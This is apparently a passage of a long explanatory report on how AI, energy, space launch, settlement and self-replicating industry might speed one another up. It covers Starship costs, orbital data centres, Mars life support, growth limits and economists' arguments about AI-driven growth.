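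Synthetic jet fuel would benefit most from cheap electricity. Ordinary jet fuel usually costs 50 to 80 cents a litre, less than the electricity alone for a litre of synthetic fuel, so synthetic fuel can't compete until electricity gets much cheaper. It also needs cheaper equipment. A fuel plant that runs only when the sun shines is idle about three-quarters of the time, which makes its equipment about four times as expensive per litre as in a plant that runs around the clock. Power that is cheap all day is therefore much more useful to industry than power that is cheap only at midday.

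Carbon removal would need enormous amounts of energy. Removing 10 billion tonnes of CO₂ from the air each year, about a quarter of what people emit from fossil fuels, would use 20,000 terawatt-hours. That is almost two-thirds of the electricity the world used in 2025.

Cheap energy would make the most difference to people who now have little energy. Around 700 million people have no electricity, and a panel with a battery can reach a village decades before a power line does. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, mostly because families, farms and factories wanted to escape high prices and blackouts. Those who could afford panels gained a great deal, but they bought less power from the grid, which left poorer customers to cover more of its fixed costs. Countries that depend on selling oil and gas would lose income and influence. China, which makes more than 80% of the world's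 panels, would gain some, though less than an oil exporter has, because panels keep working for decades after the last delivery, while a country that loses its oil supply is in trouble within weeks.

### Waste heat

However cheap energy becomes, people can't go on using more and more of it on Earth. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 20 terawatts. The physicist Tom Murphy has worked out what happens if that use grows by 2.3% a year, a rate he chose because it means a tenfold increase every century. It would reach 1% of the absorbed sunlight, or 1,220 terawatts, after

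ln(1,220 ÷ 20) ÷ ln(1.023) ≈ 180 years

Heat on that scale would warm the planet by about 2 °C, even if nobody burned fossil fuels. Two centuries later, people would be releasing as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun. The surface would then be around 50 °C hotter, and effects such as extra water vapour would add to that warming.

The limit applies to fusion, fission, geothermal power and solar power beamed down from orbit, all of which add heat at the surface. Panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, so they could supply more energy than these sources, but they can't collect more sunlight than reaches the ground. The economy could also keep growing without using more energy if people found more valuable ways to use the energy they had.

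At today's growth rates, all this is a problem for the distant future. It would come much sooner with the growth that a Singularity implies. If self-copying factories doubled the world's energy use every year, that use would pass 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs in about six years. After that, the factories would have to move off the planet to keep growing.

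## Space exploration: reusable rockets, orbital industry and settlement

Moving factories into space requires rockets, and for decades launch companies discarded nearly every rocket after one flight. Elon Musk's company SpaceX wants to end this practice with Starship, the most powerful rocket ever flown. In November 2026, Starship's upper stage returned from orbit to its launch tower for the first time. Musk hopes to use Starship to put data centres in orbit and build a city on Mars.

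### The rocket equation

A rocket speeds up by throwing exhaust backwards, and it has to carry its propellant until it burns it. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the resulting formula in 1903:

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

To reach low Earth orbit, a rocket needs enough propellant for a total velocity change of about 9.4 km/s. About 7.8 km/s of this is orbital speed, and roughly 1.6 km/s makes up for losses to gravity and air resistance on the way up. With exhaust at 3.5 km/s, about what methane engines achieve, the starting mass must be e^(9.4 ÷ 3.5), or about 15, times the mass that reaches orbit.

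The mass that reaches orbit includes engines and empty tanks. If these make up a fifteenth of the starting mass, there is no room for cargo. Most rockets therefore have two stages and drop the heavy first one on the way up. Even so, Starship weighs more than 5,000 tonnes at launch, and SpaceX designed the current version to carry 100 tonnes of cargo, or about 2% of that.

### Why reuse matters more than cheap energy

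A kilogram in orbit 400 km up has about 33 megajoules more energy than it had on the ground, nearly 30 of them from its speed and the rest from its height. That is about 9 kilowatt-hours, or around a dollar's worth of energy. Rockets waste most of the energy in their fuel, but a full load of methane and oxygen for Starship costs only about $1 million, or $10 per kilogram of cargo. Free energy would hardly lower the price of a launch, because most of the money goes to the rocket and the people who build, repair and fly it.

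Suppose a rocket costs $100 million to build and carries 100 tonnes, and each flight costs $10 million for staff and repairs plus $1 million for propellant.

| Flights per rocket | Cost per flight | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $111 million | $1,110 |
| 10 | $21 million | $210 |
| 100 | $12 million | $120 |

Most of the saving from reusing a rocket comes in the first ten flights. After that, the cost of repairs and staff matters more than the cost of the rocket. For example, NASA reused the Space Shuttle's orbiter and boosters, but they needed months of expensive work between flights, and putting a kilogram into orbit cost about $54,500.

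### Prices charged and costs hoped for

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, cites NASA figures for the cost of launching a kilogram to orbit. The historical average was $18,500, and the Falcon 9 rocket brought the cost down to about $2,700 in 2010. SpaceX wants Starship to bring it at least 99% below the historical average, to $185 or less.

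These numbers are not directly comparable, because the figure of $2,700 per kilogram assumes a full load on a Falcon 9 that is not recovered. The rocket carries less when it reserves fuel to land its first stage, so customers who fill it pay more per kilogram.

| Launch | Dollars per kilogram | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 18,500 | average cost |
| Falcon 9, nothing recovered | 2,700 | price |
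| Falcon 9, first stage recovered | about 4,000 | price |
| Falcon 9, first stage reused | about 1,700 | SpaceX's own cost, from an executive's remark in 2020 |
| Starship, booked for a space station in 2029 | about 900 | price, if the station uses all 100 tonnes |
| Starship, long-term | 185 | goal |

Reuse has therefore lowered SpaceX's costs much more than its prices. The company has flown one Falcon 9 first stage 34 times, but it launches more than 80% of the world's cargo by mass, so it has little reason to pass on the savings. In the Google paper *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) forecast that prices could fall to $200 per kilogram or less by the mid-2030s. In the worked example, the cost alone reaches that level only after each rocket has flown about eleven times, and no Starship upper stage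 has flown twice.

### What Starship has done so far

Starship has flown 15 times since April 2023, with ten successes and five failures. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released 26 Starlink internet satellites, although one of the upper stage's six engines shut down early. Spaceflight Now's *Starship returns to Earth; rocket splashes down north of Hawaii* (2026) reports that controllers ended the flight after three hours, much earlier than planned.

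The next flight took off on 13 November. About 22 and a half hours later, the upper stage flipped upright over the launch site and the tower's mechanical arms caught it, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). SpaceX had hoped to catch the first stage too, but the booster ran short of fuel and came down in the sea.

SpaceX caught three Starship first stages in 2024 and 2025 and has flown two first stages a second time. It has recovered both stages of the rocket, but never on the same flight. Starship's two orbital flights each carried about 44 tonnes, less than half the planned load. Starship has demonstrated orbital launch, but full and rapid reuse is still only a design goal. The hardest part may be building a heat shield that survives repeated re-entries without long repairs.

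Starship also reaches orbit with almost empty tanks, so it can't go much further without refuelling. The upper stage holds about 1,500 tonnes of propellant, so filling it would take 15 tanker flights carrying 100 tonnes each. Full tanks would give a ship with 100 tonnes of cargo about another 8 km/s, enough to leave for Mars.

Nobody has yet transferred liquid methane and oxygen between spacecraft in orbit. Spacecraft have passed ordinary propellants to one another since 1978, but methane and oxygen have to stay extremely cold, and they float around the tank instead of settling at the pump. Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026) reports that SpaceX has moved several tonnes of oxygen between tanks within one ship, but never from ship to ship. The company plans to attempt a ship-to-ship transfer in early 2027.

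### Data centres in orbit

The most ambitious commercial plan for Starship is to launch AI chips into orbit, where solar panels would power them. A satellite that orbits along the line between day and night stays in sunlight almost all the time. Above the atmosphere, a solar panel rated at one kilowatt would produce about 32 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with 5.5 in a sunny desert, and it would need hardly any batteries.

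Google's Project Suncatcher would use this sunlight to run the company's own AI chips. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a cluster of 81 satellites within a one-kilometre radius, close enough for lasers to carry data between them quickly. SpaceX wants up to a million satellites and expects to start launching them as early as 2028. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that tight clusters do the heavy computing and scattered satellites closer to users relay the results.

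In November 2025, the start-up Starcloud used a SpaceX rocket to launch a satellite with a high-end Nvidia chip, then ran a small language model on the chip. SpaceX later told investors, incorrectly, that nobody had ever operated AI computing in orbit. Orbital data centres are still only designs.

Abundant sunlight is a weaker financial reason to put data centres in orbit than it seems. A high-end AI chip draws about 1.25 kilowatts, so at the average cost of solar power on the ground, its electricity for five years costs $2,400. SpaceX aims for satellites that support 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, or 12.5 kg for each chip. Launching that much costs about $34,000 at $2,700 per kilogram, and $2,500 at $200 per kilogram, the price that Google's researchers hope for in the 2030s. Even at the lower price, the launch would use up the whole saving on electricity, and the satellite would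 be an additional cost. American data centres may pay twice as much for electricity, which would double the saving.

Speed is a better argument for orbital computing, since AI companies care more about getting power quickly than about its price. But SpaceX estimates that adding 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year would require launching about a million tonnes each year. It launched 2,213 tonnes in 2025. At 100 tonnes per flight, Starship would have to take off about 27 times a day.

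Satellites can lose heat only by radiating it, because a vacuum carries no heat away. A panel at 57 °C radiates about 1,200 watts per square metre, counting both sides. A 100-megawatt data centre would therefore need about 83,000 square metres of radiator, or about a dozen football pitches, and roughly four times that area of solar panels. The radiators are feasible, but they add weight. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes saving some of that weight by combining solar cells, chips and radiators in the same panels.

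Radiation flips bits in memory and slowly damages chips. Google tested its chips in a proton beam, and the memory began to show irregularities only at nearly three times the dose it would receive in five years behind shielding. That is encouraging for low orbit, though a beam test can't reproduce years in space.

*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) notes that data centres on Earth rely on human maintenance. If 9% of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, only 62% would still work after five years. SpaceX plans to remove weak chips before launch and move work from failed satellites to working ones. SpaceX's prospectus warns that the company's industrial plans for space "may not achieve commercial viability", as quoted in Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities*.

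### Sending the power down instead

The American engineer Peter Glaser proposed in 1968 that satellites could collect sunlight and beam the energy to Earth as microwaves. Gerard O'Neill later hoped that such satellites would pay for his space colonies. In 2023 a Caltech satellite demonstrated the principle on a tiny scale by sending a detectable microwave signal to a rooftop in California.

A data centre in orbit only has to transmit its results to Earth, whereas a power satellite loses perhaps half its energy on the way to the grid. In 2024 NASA estimated that two designs for power satellites would deliver electricity in 2050 at 61 cents and $1.59 per kilowatt-hour, which is 14 and 36 times the present cost of solar power on the ground. Much cheaper launches and satellites could make orbital power competitive, but solar panels and batteries on Earth are also improving. Orbital power may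 make sense first for remote military bases, where fuel is already expensive.

### Back to the Moon

In April 2026 four astronauts flew around the Moon on NASA's Artemis II mission, the first people to travel there since 1972. NASA plans a docking test in Earth orbit for 2027 and a Moon landing, Artemis IV, for 2028. A NASA capsule would carry the crew to lunar orbit, and a lander built by SpaceX or Blue Origin would take two of them to the surface.

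If NASA uses Starship, the schedule depends on refuelling the ship in orbit. Estimates of the number of tanker flights needed range from six to more than twenty. In *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need*, Dinner (2026) writes that the number is still unknown and that the ship would have to refuel in two different orbits. Spaceflight Now doubts that SpaceX can be ready by 2028. The doubt is reasonable because the company has not yet transferred propellant between two ships.

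China aims to land two astronauts on the Moon by 2030 with a simpler plan. One rocket would launch the lander and another the crew, and the two craft would dock in lunar orbit without refuelling. China tested the lander's descent and take-off on Earth in August 2025, and its robots have already brought back samples from the far side of the Moon. China seems more likely to keep to its schedule, although a refuelled Starship could deliver far more of the cargo that a permanent base needs.

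### Living on Mars

Musk has a large financial interest in settling Mars. According to *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026), an article on the prospectus, he can earn a billion SpaceX shares if the company reaches certain stock-market values and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars, which nobody has yet visited.

Musk has talked of carrying 100 people per ship and about a tonne of cargo per settler, so a million settlers would need 20,000 ships. If each ship needed 15 tanker flights, the total would be 320,000 launches. At SpaceX's goal of $185 per kilogram, the launches alone would cost about $6 million per settler, or about $2 million if each ship needed only five tankers. In 2016 Musk hoped for a ticket price of around $200,000.

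The settlers would also need air, water and food. Each day, a person uses about 0.8 kg of oxygen, 3 kg of water for drinking and cooking, and nearly 2 kg of packaged food. The International Space Station recycles 98% of its water, but its food comes from Earth. Shipping food to a million people on Mars would take more than 6,000 Starship loads a year, so they would have to grow their own.

Closed farms are hard to keep in balance. In 1991 eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona with its own fields and a small rainforest. Microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and after 16 months oxygen had fallen from 21% of the air to about 14%, so the managers had to pump more in. A Chinese team did better in 2017 and 2018, when volunteers lived for 370 days in a sealed laboratory that recycled 98% of its materials, though its electricity and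 spare parts still came from outside.

Mars has useful raw materials, including ice and a thin atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Between 2021 and 2023, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover split carbon dioxide to make 122 grams of oxygen, enough for one person to breathe for about three and a half hours. Refilling a Starship for the trip home would take nearly 1,200 tonnes of oxygen. To make that much in the 26 months between favourable launch dates, a plant would have to produce it at more than 5,000 times the instrument's peak rate.

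Much more radiation reaches the ground on Mars than on Earth because Mars has no global magnetic field and very little air. NASA's Curiosity rover measured 0.64 millisieverts a day, nearly a hundred times the natural average on Earth. A settler without shielding would pass NASA's career limit for astronauts, 600 millisieverts, in about two and a half years. A few metres of soil would block most of the radiation, so settlers could limit their exposure by living mainly underground.

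Low gravity is harder to assess, because there are almost no data. Gravity on Mars is 38% as strong as on Earth. Astronauts in weightlessness lose bone and muscle, and exercise only partly prevents it. The longest anyone has lived in partial gravity is about three days, on the Moon. 38% might be enough for adults but not for pregnancy or growing children, in which case Mars could have a research station but not a self-sustaining population. An experiment with mammals in a rotating satellite could test this long before anyone moved there.

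### How many people make an independent settlement?

Estimates of how many settlers an independent colony needs differ mainly because people mean different things by independence. In 2020 Jean-Marc Salotti, a French engineer, compared the hours of work that survival requires with the hours a group has available. Larger groups do better because one greenhouse or workshop can serve many people. He calculated that 110 settlers could be enough to survive if supplies from Earth stopped.

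This number is plausible only if the settlers live very simply. It is also too small for a healthy gene pool over many generations, though frozen sperm and embryos could solve that. Modern industry is much harder to reproduce. A machine that prints the most advanced computer chips contains more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers, which have suppliers of their own. Chips weigh so little that a Martian city could import them for decades, but a city that relied on those imports would not survive long without Earth.

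Musk's figure of a million people is a guess at how many would be needed to run all the industries an independent settlement requires. Nobody has made a convincing list of those industries, and better automation would reduce the number. With robots run by AGI, or with a nanofactory, a small town might be enough. Independent settlement therefore remains conjecture and depends on other technologies at least as much as on rockets.

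### Factories and probes that copy themselves

In 1980 a NASA summer study worked out how a factory on the Moon might copy itself. Rockets would deliver a "seed" of about 100 tonnes, made up of mining robots, chemical plants, workshops and solar panels. The seed would build a second factory from lunar soil within a year, and every factory would then copy itself once a year, giving 1,024 factories after ten years.

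The difficulty is the parts that the factory can't make. If Earth had to supply just 4% of each copy, such as chips and precision bearings, it would need to deliver about 4,100 tonnes over the first ten years and 4.2 million tonnes over twenty. The twenty-year total is about 1,900 times what SpaceX launched in 2025, so rocket deliveries of this small share would limit how fast the factories could multiply. No one has built a machine that comes close to making all its own parts from raw soil.

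Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then both at Oxford, extended the idea to other galaxies in *Eternity in six hours* (2013). In their scenario, robots mine the planet Mercury and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. Each new collector powers more mining, so the work takes only about three decades. The collectors then power launchers that fire self-copying probes at other galaxies. At half the speed of light, the probes could reach about 116 million galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of range.

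Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that the launches would need only about six hours of the Sun's output. The Sun gives off about 8 × 10³⁰ joules in that time, and each kilogram moving at half the speed of light has 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules of kinetic energy. With perfectly efficient launchers, that energy could send about 5,000 tonnes to each galaxy.

The calculation shows that energy is not the obstacle, but it leaves open whether anyone could build the probes, which would have to slow down on arrival and still work after millions of years. Both the lunar factory and the probes are conjectured, since they depend on a self-copying machine that nobody has fully designed.

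### Why growth has to slow down

Self-copying factories could grow exponentially in the solar system for a while. If they doubled humanity's energy use every year, that use would match the Sun's entire output in about 44 years. Doubling it again the following year would require a second star, and the nearest one is more than four light-years away, so growth would have to slow.

The same problem gets worse with distance. Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years a civilisation can occupy at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. If stars are spread evenly, the resources within reach grow as t³ at best, and their growth rate is

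3 ÷ t per year

| Years of expansion at the speed of light | Fastest possible growth in resources |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30% a year |
| 130 | 2.3% a year |
| 1,000 | 0.3% a year |
| 10,000 | 0.03% a year |

An exponential curve keeps the same percentage growth rate forever, so it eventually overtakes any cubic curve. Slower ships would shrink the sphere they can reach but not its percentage growth rate at any given time. The Milky Way is a fairly thin disc, so the reachable volume within it would eventually grow roughly with the square of time.

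Space allows far more growth than Earth's waste-heat limit does, but it can't sustain exponential growth indefinitely. At 2.3% growth a year, energy use would match the Sun's output in about 1,350 years. Some 1,100 years later it would match the output of 100 billion suns, roughly the number of stars in the galaxy. Light takes more than 70,000 years to travel from Earth to the galaxy's far edge, so expansion couldn't keep pace. Further growth would then have to come from making better use of the same resources.

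### What would change

Satellites have already changed daily life through navigation, weather forecasts and communications. By March 2026 Starlink had about 10.3 million subscribers, many of them in places that cables don't reach. Cheaper launches would extend such services first, and also allow larger telescopes and more probes to the outer planets.

Materials from space will probably be valuable in space long before they are worth bringing to Earth. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission returned 122 grams of an asteroid in 2023 at a cost of about $10 million a gram. But anyone who could make a tonne of propellant from lunar ice would not have to launch it from Earth. Leaving the Moon takes less than a twentieth as much energy per kilogram as leaving Earth, and the Moon has no air to slow cargo down, so SpaceX hopes to send cargo off the surface with an electromagnetic launcher. If large amounts of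 platinum or gold did reach Earth, their prices would fall, which would help manufacturers and hurt mining countries.

A space settlement would matter most if it could survive without Earth, though people disagree about whether settlement would lower or raise the risk of human extinction. It would also become a separate society fairly quickly. A radio message takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so settlers there could not hold a live conversation with people on Earth or wait for instructions from them in an emergency. They would need their own laws, including rules about who controls the air supply.

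In the very long run, space determines how large civilisation can become. The Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much energy as people use today. At the present average of 2.4 kilowatts per person, that could support more than 10²³ people, compared with about eight billion now. Many of them might be emulated minds or other AI systems, which could live in a vacuum and wouldn't need farms. A civilisation spread across the galaxy would have even more room, but a message to a star 1,000 light-years away would take at least 2,000 years to get a reply. No government could rule over such distances, so the descendants of one species would probably become many separate civilisations.

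## How the six technologies depend on one another

A factory on the Moon or an independent town on Mars would need machines that run and repair themselves, so large-scale expansion into space depends on AI. AI depends on chips and electricity. Similar links connect all six technologies, but only AI could speed up all the others. People who expect a Singularity disagree mainly about whether AI would take years or many decades to do this.

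| Technology | What it needs from the others | What it offers the others |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | electricity; chips, which are ordinary nanotechnology | design, analysis and control for all five |
| Human-machine interfaces | AI to decode brain signals; smaller sensors | recordings of the brain, which emulation would need |
| Genetic engineering | AI to design proteins and interpret DNA | designed proteins for nanotechnology; perhaps cleverer researchers a generation later |
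| Nanotechnology | AI to plan and check millions of steps | better chips, sensors and materials |
| Cheap energy | AI to control fusion plasma; better materials | electricity for data centres and factories |
| Space exploration | automation; solar panels | room to grow beyond Earth's waste-heat limit |

Some of these links are requirements, while others are only helpful. AI can't run without chips, but solar panels got cheaper for decades with hardly any AI.

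### What AI needs

In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's total, and would use about 945 by 2030. That increase of 530 terawatt-hours over six years is smaller than the growth in solar generation in 2025 alone, which was roughly 640. The world can therefore generate enough electricity for AI, but getting it to a particular site is harder. Builders can finish a data centre in two or three years, but a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight. The IEA thought such delays could hold up about a fifth of planned data centres.

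Forecasts that a shortage of electricity would halt AI have usually assumed that computers don't improve. Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, calculated that the internet would need all the world's electricity by about 2063 unless a new kind of computer was developed. But existing kinds of computer can become much more efficient. Between 2010 and 2018, the amount of computing in data centres grew more than sixfold, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%. AI has since made their electricity use grow much faster.

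Chips are harder to replace than electricity, because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024. AI can ease the shortage a little by making better use of existing chips. In 2025 Google said its AI system AlphaEvolve had found a scheduling method that frees up 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide.

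### What AI has already done for the others

Protein structure prediction is the best-known case. A protein's folded shape largely determines what it does, and measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind trained its AI system AlphaFold on about 170,000 shapes measured over five decades. In a blind test in 2020, most of its predictions were about as accurate as measurements, and by 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) says that in some ways this matched millions of researcher-years of laboratory work. The comparison is generous, since nobody would have measured most of those proteins and some of the predictions are unreliable.

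In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a previously unknown enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. Together the copies ran for nearly 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. CNN then reported a dispute over credit in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, but did not accuse the company of deliberate copying. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them.

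The dispute bears on how much of the idea was Claude's. It matters less for the speed of the search, which people could not have matched by hand. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do, and finding out takes laboratory work.

AI has also controlled fusion plasma. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne used a neural network to control a small tokamak. The network took in about 90 magnetic measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnet coils ten thousand times a second. It had learned by trial and error in a simulator, and it held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate plasmas at once. In 2024 a team led from Princeton used AI at a tokamak in San Diego to predict one kind of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and avoid it. DeepMind is now working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems on SPARC. Better control could spare the company many failed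 experimental runs, but it would still have to finish construction and obtain tritium.

In space, AI replaces human drivers, who are too far away to react in time. NASA's Perseverance rover drove 17.7 km in its first Martian year and steered itself around obstacles for 88% of that distance. A settlement would need machines that can also dig, build and make repairs, which is far harder than driving.

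In each of these cases, people had already supplied good data or a good simulator. The AI that arranged molecules at Oak Ridge and the decoder that lets T15 speak also relied on plenty of quick feedback. AI has done much less where researchers have to wait months for each new piece of data.

### The case for a fast transformation

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts that powerful AI would make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He imagines millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he adds that each copy would work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, except when it had to wait for the physical world.

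He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Biologists noticed CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. He argues that if such discoveries need someone clever enough to see them, more clever researchers should make them sooner. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on hundreds at once.

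Biologists worked out in 2005 that CRISPR's odd sequences came from viruses, but they first needed a large stock of virus DNA for comparison. Part of the delay was therefore a lack of data, which extra intelligence would not have supplied immediately. This weakens CRISPR as an example of a discovery that more intelligence could have sped up.

Amodei allows for this kind of delay. He doubts that anyone could fit a century of biology into one year, because many experiments have to be run one after another and each takes time. He also rejects the idea that a Singularity could transform the world in seconds or days, because he thinks intelligence has limits.

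MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the argument to technology in general. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. If the trends they saw in 2025 continued, AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year, because each year the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold and the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. They calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would require about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade.

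At 4% a year, research effort grows about 50-fold in a century, which keeps progress steady as ideas get harder to find. Making that century of progress in a decade would take about ten times more effort again, or 500-fold growth, if doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. Even in MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research effort. That would be more than enough, so the forecast depends on everything else that research needs.

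### One slow step

Tasks that AI can't do limit the speed of AI research, and the same holds for any other process. If a tenth of it stays at the old speed, the whole runs at most ten times as fast. The general formula is

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (slow share + remaining share ÷ speed-up of the rest)

| Share that stays at the old speed | Rest 2 times as fast | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Rest instantaneous |
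|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If a tenth of the work is slow, speeding up the rest a hundredfold instead of tenfold less than doubles the overall speed. Shrinking the slow part then helps far more than improving the AI.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies the same reasoning to whole economies. When farming became far more productive, food got cheap and farming's share of the economy shrank. People spent more of their money on services that had improved more slowly, and those services came to determine how fast the economy grew. Growth therefore depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

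Charles Jones often points out how little growth computers brought. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, quotes him as saying that a desktop computer today is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. American economic growth stayed near 2% a year over that period. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones explains that computers do certain steps very quickly, such as inverting a matrix, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

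Jones and Tonetti (2026) built a model around such "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Its key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When the elasticity is below 1, every task is essential, and no amount of the others can make up for a missing one. When it is exactly one half, their formula reduces to the one in the table.

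If automation continues in its historical pattern, the model predicts growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, so the formula must fail before then. Growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger who heard Jones speak, argues that automation will come earlier than Jones expects. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

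The two sides are partly forecasting different things. AGI would remove every weak link that consists of thinking, including the choice of matrix, leaving physical delays and the need for human permission as the remaining obstacles. Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario describes a world in which AI falls short of that for another half-century. It is a reasonable forecast for such a world, but we can infer little from it about what would happen after AGI.

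### Waiting for patients

Suppose a drug needs five years of discovery and laboratory work, followed by seven years of trials and official review. If AI cuts the first part to six months, patients get the drug after 7.5 years instead of 12, which is only 1.6 times as fast. If trials and review also shrink to one year in total, patients get it after 1.5 years, which is eight times as fast.

So far, AI has mainly shortened the first part of drug development. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target in the body and design a molecule for it, and had a candidate drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis in about 18 months. It selected the molecule in early 2021. Results from a 71-patient trial appeared in June 2025, and the drug still needed a larger trial.

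Amodei thinks that a year from start to finish is realistic for drugs that work well. Trials are slow, he argues, largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. Statistics support him. A standard trial needs roughly

patients per group = 16 ÷ d²

where d is the average benefit divided by the spread of outcomes among patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group, and a strong one with d = 0.8 needs 25. The trial of gene editing for hereditary angioedema needed only 80 people because the treatment prevented most attacks.

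Testing a drug's safety takes many patients, however well the drug works. To have a 95% chance of seeing one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000, doctors have to treat about 3,000 people. Testing also takes time. Amodei says regulators could arguably have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in two months instead of nine. But American regulators wanted about two months of follow-up after the second dose alone. Better simulations might one day replace some of this waiting, though researchers would first have to check them against real patients.

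MacAskill and Moorhouse give several replies to the bottleneck argument. One is that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could produce a century's worth of progress even if medicine didn't advance. This may be true of progress in general, but it doesn't help with the other five technologies, because mathematics can't speed up physical processes such as a child's growth. Their stronger reply is that AI could extract far more information from each experiment and run many more in parallel. KJ Muldoon's doctors showed how much room there is to speed up medical work when they developed his treatment in six months and got approval within a week.

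Parallel work doesn't help when each attempt depends on the result of the previous one. Favourable dates for a flight to Mars come every 26 months, so a team that wants to learn from one landing before trying again gets four or five attempts in a decade. A trial of an anti-ageing drug takes years unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts longer life.

### Robots that build robots

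An industrial explosion would remove another bottleneck, the shortage of workers and factories. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from the premise that an AI able to do every job on a computer could also control a robot. Machines operated remotely by people are already strong and precise enough for most physical work. A $30,000 robot that replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of round-the-clock work.

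To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder used the US government's input–output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest possible growth of an economy that makes all its own inputs. In a simplified example, suppose machinery worth $100 makes $80 worth of new machinery a year, $10 of which replaces what wears out. The stock then grows by 70% a year. The US economy grows far more slowly today because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and extra factories would have no one to staff them.

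Binder finds that physical output could double about once a year if robots did the work using 2017 production methods. With construction time included, output would still double in well under two years. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

The start would be slower because nearly all of today's factories make things other than robots. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first.

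Binder also answers the bottleneck argument. If people still have to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to that one, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of people. The speed-up formula gives the same ceiling for a slow share of 5%, but the arithmetic can't settle how much growth to expect. Jones and Tonetti see such a ceiling as the reason growth stays modest, while Binder expects engineers to automate the last tasks before the economy reaches it.

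Regulation could slow the build-out, but Binder thinks competition would defeat a ban, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. In an interview with the research organisation Forethought, he argued that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. His claim that an automated economy could start almost anywhere is too strong for the early years, because such an economy would need advanced chips, and a few governments control the companies that make them.

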